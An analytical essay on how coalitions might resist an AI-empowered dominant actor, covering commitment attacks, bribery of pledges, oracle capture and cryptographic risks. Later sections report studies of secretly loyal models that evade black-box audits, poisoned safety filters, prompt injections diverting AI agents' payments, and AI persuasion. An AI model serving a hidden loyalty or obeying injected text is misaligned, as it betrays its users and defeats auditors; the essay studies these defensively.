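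Easier search and bargaining would probably help a small group of plotters less than it would help a million citizens who have never met. Twelve officers who trained together, for example, hardly need software to introduce them. Forethought says small cliques with clear interests often find it easier to recognise those interests and act on them, and suggests that this is why tyrants have tried to limit people's ability to form networks.

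A ruler already in power has a further advantage because it can impose monitoring on its subordinates. An AI system could read every officer's messages and find signs of disloyalty. But officers who privately opposed an unlawful order could use a conditional pledge against the ruler, promising to refuse the order if enough of their colleagues did, provided they could sign without the ruler finding out.

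Forethought warns that confidential coordination tools could help price-fixers, crime rings and coup plotters. But it argues that the tools would also help the rest of society organise against such groups, and that the benefits of better coordination are very large. It adds that somebody will almost inevitably build the tools, so careful developers can influence which versions spread by starting early. It still considers it an open question whether the benefits outweigh the harms.

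The reply is reasonable for a cartel, which has to keep operating for years and leaves evidence in its prices. It is less convincing for a coup, because society can organise against a plot only after learning of it, and a successful coup might be over within a day. The public would need its pledges in place beforehand, such as an agreement among officials to disobey anyone who seized power illegally.

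Cartels may not need any of these tools. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues let simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. When one undercut the others, they lowered prices for a time and then gradually raised them again. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer reported in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) that pricing agents built on language models also reached high prices without being told to collude.

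Collusion is especially easy to sustain on prices because sellers can see one another's prices at once and compete again every day, so a seller that cheats soon loses by it. People plotting a coup have neither advantage, since they must hide their intentions and act only once. The pricing experiments are therefore weak evidence that AI would help anyone seize power, though they are strong evidence that it can help companies exploit their customers.

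Disclosure laws could favour public coalitions over plots, because plotters need secrecy while a public coalition can recruit openly and publish its members' names. Such laws could require coordination services to disclose who had signed a pledge once it had more than a certain number of signatories. This would do little harm to a treaty among governments, but citizens organising against a ruler who punishes dissent need secrecy as much as plotters do, and disclosure would give that ruler a list of their names.

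## What if the dominant actor makes binding commitments first?

Any tool that makes a promise believable can also make a threat believable. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) lists escrow payments and assurance contracts as commitment devices that could help AI agents cooperate. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that credible commitments may also lead to extortion and races to commit first. A dominant actor may well win such a race, because it can decide alone while a coalition has to agree on terms first.

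### The coin and the doomsday machine

*Stackelberg Attacks* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) illustrates the danger with a two-player game. The first player has a coin and decides whether to hand it over. The second then decides whether to set off a doomsday machine that ruins them both. The second player can threaten to use the machine unless it gets the coin, but the threat is not credible, because carrying it out after a refusal would only hurt the second player too. The first player therefore keeps the coin.

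Now suppose the second player can first hand control of the machine to a program that nobody can switch off, and that will set off the machine if the coin does not arrive. Refusing now means certain ruin, so the holder gives up the coin. The machine never goes off, and the second player loses nothing by making the threat. *Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) models a contract as removing some of its owner's later options, and here the contract removes the second player's option of backing down.

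The holder could have saved the coin by committing first. If it had already locked the coin away for good, the second player would have gained nothing by arming the machine.

The ten actors could face a similar threat. When all ten refuse the dominant actor's terms, each has a net gain of 2. Suppose the dominant actor threatens to impose a further loss of 2.5 on everyone who refuses, even after it has backed down. They might not believe this, since punishing them after a defeat would hurt the dominant actor and gain it nothing. But if it has bound itself to punish them, each actor expects to lose 0.5 by refusing, so all ten give in and no punishment follows. If the ten had irrevocably bound themselves to refuse before the threat, the dominant actor would have had no reason to make it. In the worst case, both sides bind themselves at the same time, without seeing what the other has done. The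 ten then refuse, the dominant actor punishes them, and everyone is worse off than if it had backed down without punishing them.

An actor can also make its commitments depend on another actor's commitments. Landis and Schwartzbach (2024), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, give the example of the letters of last resort, in which a British prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. An order to retaliate should deter an attack. But suppose an enemy with perfect spies has already ordered its own submarines to strike if the letter calls for retaliation. The prime minister must then either provoke an attack or leave the country without a deterrent.

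### Agreements that survive side contracts

A side contract is a binding contract that a party makes outside the main agreement and that changes the incentives within it. Landis and Schwartzbach call a game Stackelberg resilient if its outcome stays the same no matter who can add side contracts or in what order. The name comes from the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 modelled a leading firm that commits to a strategy before its rival does. The coin game is not resilient, because a single side contract moves the coin.

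Going first is generally an advantage. In Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach's model it is never a disadvantage, because a player with nothing useful to commit to can publish an empty contract. A later commitment may come too late to help. In a three-player example from Landis and Schwartzbach, one player threatens another, and the third can defuse the threat by promising in advance to respond in a way that makes it harmless. If the third player commits last, the promise fails because keeping it would then only hurt the player who made it. Landis and Schwartzbach prove more generally that once a player has a successful attack, giving another player the final contract cannot restore the original outcome. A coalition that published its contract after the dominant actor's could be in this position.

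Testing whether an agreement is resilient is easy with two players who each see every move. With more than two players, Landis and Schwartzbach show that no efficient method works in general, assuming a standard conjecture in computer science. A coalition of ten might still prove that a particular contract is safe, but it could not rely on a general-purpose checker. *Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (2024), which studies attacks on a major blockchain, assumes that the attacker commits first and leaves open what happens when everyone can commit.

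Two contracts with the same purpose can differ in resilience. Landis and Schwartzbach compare two escrow contracts that hold a buyer's payment until a purchase is complete. In one, the seller publishes a digital fingerprint of the file for sale, and both sides pay a deposit. If the buyer disputes the delivery, the contract checks the file against the fingerprint, and the buyer loses its deposit if they match.

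Suppose the file is worth 100 to the buyer, the price is 60 and the deposit is 20. An honest trade leaves the buyer with a gain of 40. But the seller can bind itself to send the wrong file unless the buyer commits to disputing the right one. A buyer that complies pays 80 for a file worth 100 and gains 20, while a buyer that refuses gains nothing. The seller earns no more than in an honest trade, so the attack depends on Landis and Schwartzbach's assumption that players will harm others when they lose nothing by it. An ordinary seller may have little reason to do this, but a dominant actor might well want to weaken its opponents.

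The other escrow contract sends disputes to an oracle, which occasionally gets them wrong. The seller could lose its payment if the buyer raised a false dispute, so the seller has no reason to provoke one, which makes the contract resilient.

### How to sink a pledge cheaply

A dominant actor can also bribe signers through side contracts. Suppose all ten actors have signed a pledge with a threshold of ten, and a sponsor will pay each remaining signer 0.5 if the pledge fails. Signers may withdraw before the pledge takes effect, but they then lose any claim to the sponsor's payment. The dominant actor promises a withdrawing signer 2.01 if that withdrawal alone makes the pledge fail, and 0.51 if others withdraw too.

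| What the other nine do | Stay in the pledge | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| All stay | 2 | 2.01 |
| At least one withdraws | 0.5 | 0.51 |

Each signer does better by withdrawing in both rows, so all ten withdraw. No single withdrawal is then pivotal, so nobody collects the 2.01. The dominant actor pays 5.1 in total to destroy a joint gain of 20. Without the sponsor's bonus, a signer who stayed in a failed pledge would get nothing, so the smaller payment could be 0.01 and the attack would cost 0.1 in total.

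The dominant actor can make the offer to only two of the ten signers. Both withdraw for the same reason, and it pays 1.02. Bribing a single signer would cost about twice as much, because that signer would be pivotal and would collect the full 2.01.

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) analyses offers of this kind. In one example, a property developer wants to buy a green area that three neighbours own jointly. The sale would leave each of them worse off, and it needs two votes to pass. The developer offers each neighbour a penny for a yes vote, plus full compensation for the harm if that vote proves decisive. All three vote yes, so no single vote is decisive and the developer pays only three pennies. Dal Bó notes that talking to each other is not enough to protect the neighbours, because a yes vote is best for each of them whatever the others do. Each neighbour needs to know only their own offer,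 so the developer can make the offers in secret.

The method fails when approval must be unanimous, because each yes vote is then decisive and the developer has to compensate everyone. By contrast, a pledge that needs all ten signers fails if just one withdraws, so the threshold that best protects the coalition from free-riding also makes it easiest to break.

The same idea has worried blockchain designers. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes an attack, devised by Andrew Miller, on systems that reward voters for siding with the majority. The attacker promises anyone who votes for a false answer slightly more than the usual reward, payable only if that answer loses. Everyone then votes for the false answer, so it wins and the attacker pays nothing. In theory, Bitcoin's mining system has the same weakness. Buterin acknowledges that it has survived anyway, perhaps because enough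 participants are altruistic to make attackers doubt they would succeed. Some coalition members might likewise refuse a bribe that would leave them slightly richer.

Large coalitions may be especially vulnerable to bribery. *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (2023) finds that small blockchain miners are cheap to bribe because they bear little of the harm they cause by joining an attack. A small firm in a coalition of ten thousand might care just as little about its own effect on a pledge. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) presents working bribery contracts for the Ethereum blockchain and concludes that such an attack would be affordable.

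### Making the pledge more expensive to break

A coalition can raise the price by changing the rules of the pledge. The table compares several rules in the ten-actor example. The sponsor's bonus is 0.5 in every row except the first.

| Rule | Cheapest way to break the pledge | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus, free withdrawal | Conditional offers to two signers | Almost 0 |
| Bonus, free withdrawal | Conditional offers to two signers | Just over 1 |
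| Outsiders can see only whether the pledge failed | Payment to one signer if it fails | Just over 2 |
| A signer that withdraws loses a deposit of 3.5 | Payment to one signer | Just over 5.5 |
| Nobody can withdraw unless all ten agree | Payment to every signer | Just over 20 |

The last rule makes every signer's consent necessary to end the pledge, so the dominant actor would have to compensate all of them. It works only if no signer can withdraw their signature alone. Smart contracts suit this because nobody can change them once they are running. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) shows that conditional commitments backed by deposits in escrow can secure good outcomes that players could not otherwise sustain.

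A lock does not protect the pledge while people are still signing. If two of the ten have yet to sign, the dominant actor can pay them to stay out on the same terms, for just over 1. If only one remains, the price is just over 2. So speed helps, and AI delegates that had already agreed on terms could all sign within minutes. But the dominant actor could commit first by publishing a standing offer to anyone who stayed out of any future coalition. The members would then know about the bribe before they started.

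Keeping withdrawals from the pledge secret makes bribes harder to target, because the dominant actor cannot directly reward a signer for withdrawing if it cannot tell who has withdrawn. But secrecy fails if a signer can prove to the dominant actor that it withdrew. The pledge must also become public once it reaches its threshold, or it will not deter anyone.

Public signatures sometimes protect against bribery better than secret ones. Dal Bó finds that secret voting is safer when voters care mainly about the result, but that public voting has advantages when voters answer to well-informed constituents who would punish them for a bad vote. Making signatures public might therefore make a government harder to bribe if its citizens strongly favour refusal, but might make a company with no such audience easier to bribe.

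Before any offer arrives, members can also agree on penalties for side deals. In Dal Bó's model, they can raise the cost of bribery as high as they like by agreeing that members who vote the outsider's way will pay those who do not, provided they have enough money and the contract is enforceable. He suggests that disciplined political parties help legislators make such deals. Control over the ten actors is worth 30 to the dominant actor, so it could afford every price in the table. To make bribing even one signer cost more than 30, each member would have to put up a deposit of at least 28 against side deals, which would tie up 280 across the ten to protect a gain of 20.

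Buterin considers a cleverer defence, in which participants arrange for just under half to accept the bribe while the rest vote honestly. The attack then fails, and the attacker has to pay the bribes. But each honest voter would earn more by taking the bribe, so the arrangement tends to break down. It also would not help a pledge that needed every signer.

### When the first commitment helps the many

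Weaker parties can also gain by committing first. *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (Landis and Schwartzbach) studies auctions in which users bid for space in the next block of transactions. In a small version, three buyers compete for two identical items. Suppose they value an item at 6, 8 and 10. Normally, the two buyers with the highest values each bid just over 6 to outbid the third.

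The keenest buyer can instead commit to bidding almost nothing if the other two commit to bidding even less, and to bidding as usual if either refuses. If both accept, the keenest buyer is guaranteed an item, and each of the others has an even chance of getting the remaining one nearly free.

| Buyer's value for an item | Gain in the usual auction | Average gain after the commitment |
|---|---|---|
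| 6 | 0 | 3 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 (commits first) | 4 | 10 |

All three buyers gain, and the seller's revenue falls from about 12 to almost nothing. The buyers have in effect formed a coalition without negotiating, although the one that committed first gains the most. The attack requires buyers to value the items fairly similarly, because a buyer who values an item much more than the others do would rather pay the usual price than enter a lottery. The first buyer can win over a few such buyers by promising them an item too. Landis and Schwartzbach find that with many buyers whose values are spread evenly, the attack almost always works if buyers outnumber items by less than 53 percent.

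*Stackelberg Attack on Protocol Fee Governance* (2024) describes how people who supply money to an automated currency exchange use a binding threat to move to a copy of it as leverage against its governing body. The advantage can also go to the other side, as in *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (2024), which describes a market where a vendor commits first and the buyer gains nothing.

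These results are theoretical, and the seller in the auction only accepts the bids. Landis and Schwartzbach stress that the attack fails if the auctioneer can undermine the buyers' commitments. A dominant actor would try to do that, and could publish its own threats or bribes before the first member acted.

### A promise of restraint

A dominant actor could also bind itself to leave the others alone, which would make a coalition unnecessary. The ten actors would then each gain 5 without losing 3 by refusing, so together they would gain 50 instead of 20. The dominant actor might make this commitment if it expected them to resist successfully or feared they would attack before it grew stronger.

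One way to make such a promise is to use AI agents with built-in limits. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) argues that if others can identify the AI system someone uses and know its restrictions, they can trust it to cooperate without knowing its user's intentions. A dominant actor could adopt agents that refuse to make coercive demands, but other actors would also need to know that it had no unrestricted agents in reserve.

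Patell and Guest (2026) ask in *Demonstrating Restraint* how the United States could convince rival states that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning lasting power to get its way in every domain. They are unsure whether such an advantage is possible, but think fear of it alone might tempt rivals into a preventive war.

Rivals might doubt a dominant actor's promise of restraint for two reasons. First, the balance of power would shift, so a penalty that looks large today might be trivial to a country that AI had made far richer. Second, intentions can change, either because new leaders take over or because power changes the current ones.

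A state cannot prove that it is restrained by making large sacrifices, because an aggressive state will make the same ones. The aggressive state has even more to gain from preventing an attack while it builds up its strength. In Patell and Guest's basic model, a promise can restrain an aggressive state only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the value of domination. For the dominant actor in the ten-actor example, the penalty must be at least 30. If advances in AI later raised the value of domination to 300, the penalty would have to rise to at least 300.

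The more speculative proposals are meant to create penalties that large. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its word. The United States might try to take them back by force, but it would then have to strike both its victim and the host at the same time. Another option is to build weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. A third is a mechanism that automatically disables important military data centres if the United States strikes first.

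Rivals would have to verify that no unrestricted weapons or AI systems existed elsewhere. They would also need assurance that a restrained AI system would not help build an unrestrained successor. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to agree to the most drastic of these measures today, and they are not sure it should.

A promise of restraint could also give the dominant actor time to grow stronger. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) applies a result from the theory of conflict to relations between humans and AI. A party whose power is growing cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is stronger, so the weaker party may prefer to act while it still can. If the ten actors disbanded in return for such a promise, they might be unable to regroup when the dominant actor broke it.

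Patell and Guest are more hopeful about cases where rivals are uncertain. Suppose a rival would suffer a loss of 10 from a preventive war and a loss of 100 from domination. It will attack only if it thinks domination is more than 10 percent likely. If it sees a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that the leader would then get it, and a 50 percent chance that the leader would then abuse it, the risk of domination is 12.5 percent. Measures that lowered only the chance of abuse, to 35 percent, would reduce that risk to 8.75 percent, which is enough to prevent the attack.

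The leader's promise may not need to be permanent. Patell and Guest suggest holding the leader's assets in escrow until a fixed period after its AI reaches an agreed level, which would give rivals time to negotiate or catch up. The ten actors could use that time to sign and lock their own pledge.

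## Could the dominant actor penetrate or manipulate the coalition's tools?

A locked pledge protects the ten actors only if the signatures are genuine and the software does what its users think it does. The dominant actor could undermine both conditions without bribing or threatening anyone. It could control some members, supply the models they use, mislead their delegates, capture the oracle or persuade members to change their minds. Forethought says that high-stakes automated negotiation needs a kind of security that isn't possible today.

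### Members who work for the other side

An assurance contract is supposed to stop signers from acting with too few partners, but a false signature can commit them to doing just that. Suppose it takes seven refusals to make the dominant actor yield, and the contract binds its signers once seven have signed. If one of the seven works for the dominant actor, the contract takes effect with only six real refusals. The dominant actor holds firm, and the six lose 3 each. If the false member had never signed, the contract would have lapsed and the six would have lost nothing.

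The coalition can protect itself by requiring one more signature than it needs. If each signature independently has a 5 percent chance of being false, seven signatures are all genuine only about 70 percent of the time, while eight include at least seven genuine ones about 94 percent of the time. The drawbacks are that an eighth member has to bear the loss of 3, and that three actors, rather than four, can now block the coalition by staying out. When all ten refusals are necessary, the coalition can't add a spare, and one controlled member is enough to make the other nine refuse at a loss and still fail.

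The dominant actor could also enroll fake firms in a large, open coalition. Requiring a deposit from each member would make fakes expensive, but a rich opponent might still pay. The coalition could instead check each firm's identity, which costs honest members less money but creates a list of names that the dominant actor might steal.

Identifying a saboteur may not be enough. In Sarker and colleagues' experiments, knowing whom to distrust did little by itself to help the agents agree.

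### Models that serve somebody else

If a member's AI delegate runs on the dominant actor's servers, that actor may be able to read everything the member tells the delegate, including the worst terms the member would accept. Running an open-weight model locally avoids this, but the model itself might be disloyal. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a specific actor's interests without its operators, auditors or users being told.

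*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025, the model turned out to consult Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called this unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of its own origins. The case shows that a model in public use can favour one person without its users having been told, though it is not evidence that anyone planned this.

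Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three sizes of an open-weight Qwen model to secretly favour one politician. When a user held extreme views that would help that politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to act. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants. They encouraged users in this way in about 70 percent of the relevant test conversations and in at most 1 percent of conversations about other politicians.

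Lamerton and Roger then tried to expose the loyalty from outside with five kinds of prompt. All five failed when the auditor didn't know whom the model served, even if the auditor knew what triggered the behaviour. When the auditor knew the politician's name, direct questioning exposed the loyalty in 10 to 17 percent of responses, depending on the model's size.

A coalition has an advantage here because it knows whom to suspect. A 10 percent success rate may also still be useful, since an auditor can ask hundreds of questions. But the rate fell to about 3 percent or less in models whose training mixed the harmful examples with a much larger amount of ordinary material. Lamerton and Roger also knew what a disloyal answer would look like, which a coalition would have to guess. They tested models that were small and old by current standards, and they think a well-resourced attacker could install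 a loyalty that works more reliably.

Inspecting the training data worked better. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how worrying each conversation was in random samples of 100. When one conversation in eight was corrupt, five of the seven with the worst rating were corrupt, and when one in 32 was corrupt, one of the three with the worst rating was. A coalition could rarely run this check, because developers who release a model's weights often keep its training data private. Lamerton and Roger also warn that an attacker might craft data that looks innocent.

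Auditors can at least examine an open-weight model's internal workings, which may reveal more than its answers. *AI Integrity* (2026) notes that a comprehensive examination is expensive for models with hundreds of billions of parameters. It also recommends cryptographically signed records of every version, so that developers can detect unauthorised changes. Coalition members could use the same records to check their downloads. This takes little effort and has become more pressing since July 2026, when, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing open-weight models.

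Members can also have models from different suppliers check one another. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a LessWrong post, argues that one actor is unlikely to have corrupted every company's models, so an honest model should detect suspicious answers from a disloyal one. The post concedes that this check fails if one company pulls far ahead of the rest, which its author considers more likely than not. A coalition may cope with that better than most customers, because it can leave out the leader's model and compare models from the trailing companies.

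The risk also depends on whether members use the same models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret loyalties in government AI* warns that when many government offices use the same few models, a handful of laboratories could subtly influence them all. But giving every member a different model isn't always safer. Suppose each model has an independent 10 percent chance of containing a flaw that the dominant actor can exploit, and that any member relying on a flawed model drops out of the refusal.

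| Refusals needed | Chance of failure if all ten members use the same model | Chance of failure if each uses a different model |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 10% | 65% |
| Seven of ten | 10% | 1% |

Using different models protects a coalition that can succeed without a few of its members, but it hurts one that needs all ten, because the dominant actor has ten chances to find a weak member. A coalition that needs all ten could instead have every member run the same three models and follow the majority. It would then fail only if at least two of the three were flawed, a 2.8 percent chance, but each member would pay for three models instead of one.

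The tools that check the models can also be corrupted. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 corrupted training examples were enough to plant a hidden weakness in a safety filter. It advises governments to buy AI from several vendors and to get their testing tools from someone other than the supplier of the system being tested.

### Text that misleads a delegate

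An AI delegate can be loyal and still be deceived. In *Magentic Marketplace*, a study led by Microsoft, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market in which AI agents acting for customers searched for businesses, questioned the businesses' own agents and paid for orders. Some businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions: fake awards, invented reviews, scares about competitors, or text disguised as instructions to the customer's agent (prompt injection).

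Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to manipulation. GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash mostly resisted it, although Gemini was somewhat vulnerable to the most aggressive prompt injections. GPT-4o and two small open-weight models were far more vulnerable, and injections often diverted all their payments to the manipulator. Fake awards and reviews also worked on the small models.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and members could now choose stronger ones. But the manipulators in the experiment used fixed texts, whereas a dominant actor could keep revising its text against a copy of a member's model until it worked. If the coalition needed all ten members, the actor would presumably start with the one that had the weakest delegate.

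Bansal and colleagues found another weakness in even the best models. Agents chose the first proposal they received 60 to 100 percent of the time and hardly ever chose the third. A dominant actor could exploit this without lying, by making its offer before the coalition does. It could also overwhelm a delegate with offers. When an agent's searches returned 100 businesses instead of three, its customers' gains fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o and by 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.

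Ordinary software can remedy hasty choices by holding every offer until a deadline and then passing on a shortlist, though this adds some delay. Prompt injection is harder to rule out, so a delegate that reads outsiders' messages should not also have the power to sign. Bansal and colleagues think their results favour leaving people in control of high-stakes transactions. A coalition could require a person to approve any commitment above a certain size, which would slow the coalition down but leave small matters to the delegates.

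Forethought suggests that an AI adjudicator should add a small penalty whenever it detects likely fraud or an attempt to manipulate it. That might discourage an ordinary litigant, but it would do little to deter a dominant actor with 30 at stake.

### A real dispute over an oracle

In March 2025, users of the prediction market Polymarket had bet about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with President Trump before April. Cryptonewz (2025) reported that the market's implied probability of "yes" jumped from 9 to 100 percent between 24 and 25 March, although there was no official agreement.

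Polymarket used an oracle called UMA to settle such questions. Anyone could propose an answer by staking $750, and anyone could challenge it. Holders of UMA's tokens voted on disputes. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*, one large holder cast many "yes" votes, and the answer stood. Polymarket acknowledged that the result had gone against its users' expectations but gave no refunds. Jakobson called the resolution premature in *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Mineral Deal Debacle Traced to Oracle Whale* and blamed a flaw in the oracle system.

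Many users suspected manipulation. The votes alone don't prove it, since a large holder might sincerely have read the question differently. The motive hardly matters for contract design, because the votes determined where the money went and anyone could gain influence over them by buying tokens.

An oracle of this kind is safe only if buying a false ruling costs more than the ruling is worth. A ruling that wrongly cancelled the ten actors' pledge could be worth up to 30 to the dominant actor, so an oracle it could capture for 20 would not protect the coalition. The coalition could instead appoint five independent judges, such as two people and three AI models from different suppliers. If the dominant actor had a 10 percent chance of capturing each one, its chance of capturing a majority would be under 1 percent. The members would have to pay five judges and wait for all of them, and the dominant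 actor might still be able to buy the judges for less than expected by offering bribes that depend on the outcome.

More precise questions would also help, and would take almost no effort to write. "Have both governments published a signed text?" leaves much less room for argument than "Has Ukraine agreed to a deal?" But the narrower question would be useless for checking whether a member has made a secret deal, since nobody publishes those.

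### Persuading the people in charge

Human approval protects a coalition only if the humans are hard to persuade. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. AI systems changed people's minds more than professional canvassers and world-championship debaters did, even when the experts chose their own issues, prepared in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses. AI also raised nearly three times as much money for a charity as professional fundraisers did. Its main advantage seems to have been speed, since experts who had been coached could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

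Covert persuasion has been far less effective. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One version quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly. They conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because users don't have to sit through a chatbot's argument. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise finds no evidence of large effects outside research settings.

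A dominant actor that supplied a country's chatbots would therefore probably gain little by secretly using them to turn the public against a coalition. The officials who negotiate with it are more exposed, because they can't avoid the conversation. But they have advisers and much more at stake than people in an online study, so the 21-point shift is a poor guide to how far a minister would move.

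Even a short warning helps people resist AI persuasion. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some of their 3,208 American participants that AI systems can be instructed to persuade and may present facts selectively. The warning roughly halved how much the AI changed their opinions, without significantly reducing their trust in AI generally. Telling participants which side the AI would argue for, in addition to the warning, made no significant difference.

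The warning is easy to give but leaves half the effect in place. A coalition could go further by limiting the length and pace of messages in its talks with the dominant actor. It could also require approval from a second official who took no part in the talks and so hasn't heard the arguments firsthand.

### Flaws in the code and the cryptography

Anyone can read a contract on a public blockchain, so the dominant actor can use its best model to search the coalition's code for mistakes. It can search the coalition's voting rules and procedures in the same way. Forethought describes AI tools that would look for weak points in a group's rules, and warns that people could exploit those weak points as well as fix them. The coalition should search first, but the side with the stronger model may find something the other missed.

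Machine-checked proofs offer better protection because they can rule out a class of errors however clever the attacker is. Writing them used to take experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written such proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it found. A pledge or an escrow contract is usually much shorter than a software library, so proving its properties should be practical.

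The difficulty is knowing what to prove. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green points out that these proofs are very sensitive to how the theorem is stated, and that checking the statement often takes human experts. A coalition might prove that nobody can withdraw a deposit before the deadline but overlook a clause that lets any member move the deadline. A proof about the contract also cannot show that the oracle is honest.

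The contract depends on cryptography, which members use to sign pledges, send private messages and confirm which program an auditor is running. A dominant actor that broke it might forge a member's withdrawal or read the coalition's correspondence. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods.

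This is good evidence that a leader in AI could find such flaws before its rivals do. Both companies reported their findings to the US government, but a dominant actor could keep a discovery to itself. However, according to the statement, the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which rest on different mathematics and are meant to withstand future quantum computers.

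Moving to post-quantum cryptography standards is the natural defence. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. In the *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026), both companies and six other large technology companies urge everyone to switch as soon as possible. A new coalition can do this more easily than they can because it has no old systems to replace.

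A post-quantum label does not guarantee that a scheme is secure. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, though this did not affect any system in use. Green, quoted by Willison (2026), argues that AI has become good at breaking codes at an ideal time, while the world is still choosing replacements, unless it ends up undermining every hard problem cryptographers rely on.

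Members could sign with two unrelated schemes, so that a forger would have to break both. But if nobody can change the pledge once it is running, members can't replace a broken scheme. The pledge could allow changes that all ten members approve, but then a member working for the dominant actor could veto the replacement.

### Open to members, closed to the opponent

Several of these defences depend on members being able to see what is going on, and the dominant actor may be able to see the same information. In November 2021, for example, thousands of people pooled about $47 million in cryptocurrency through ConstitutionDAO to bid for a first printing of the US Constitution at Sotheby's. The money was on a public blockchain, so contributors could check that it was still there, but rival bidders could also see the most the group could spend. Its real limit was lower, because it had to keep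 some money back to insure, store and move the document. The investor Ken Griffin won with $43.2 million, including fees, though he might have won even if the group had been able to hide its budget.

Disclosing a coalition's reserves would reveal even more. Suppose refusing costs each of the ten actors 3 a month and a public fund of 60 covers their losses. The dominant actor can work out that the money will last two months and plan to hold out for three. If the fund is secret, members may doubt that it exists and refuse to join. A confidential auditor or a zero-knowledge proof could confirm that the fund holds at least 30 without revealing the total. This would assure members that their first month's losses are covered, but the dominant actor wouldn't know how much longer the money could last.

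Secrets that every member knows are unlikely to stay secret. In a coalition of fifty, if each member has a 5 percent chance of being an informer, the chance of at least one informer is 92 percent. Members should therefore tell their lowest acceptable terms only to the mediator, though this makes the mediator a more attractive target. The coalition should publish the contract's code, however, because fifty members could not hide it for long and publishing it lets outside experts look for mistakes before anyone signs.

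The dominant actor could use a public list of signers to choose whom to threaten or bribe, but a secret pledge deters nobody. The coalition could keep the names sealed until it reaches its threshold and then publish them all at once. Until then, signers would have to trust a count they could not check themselves, and that count could include a false member.
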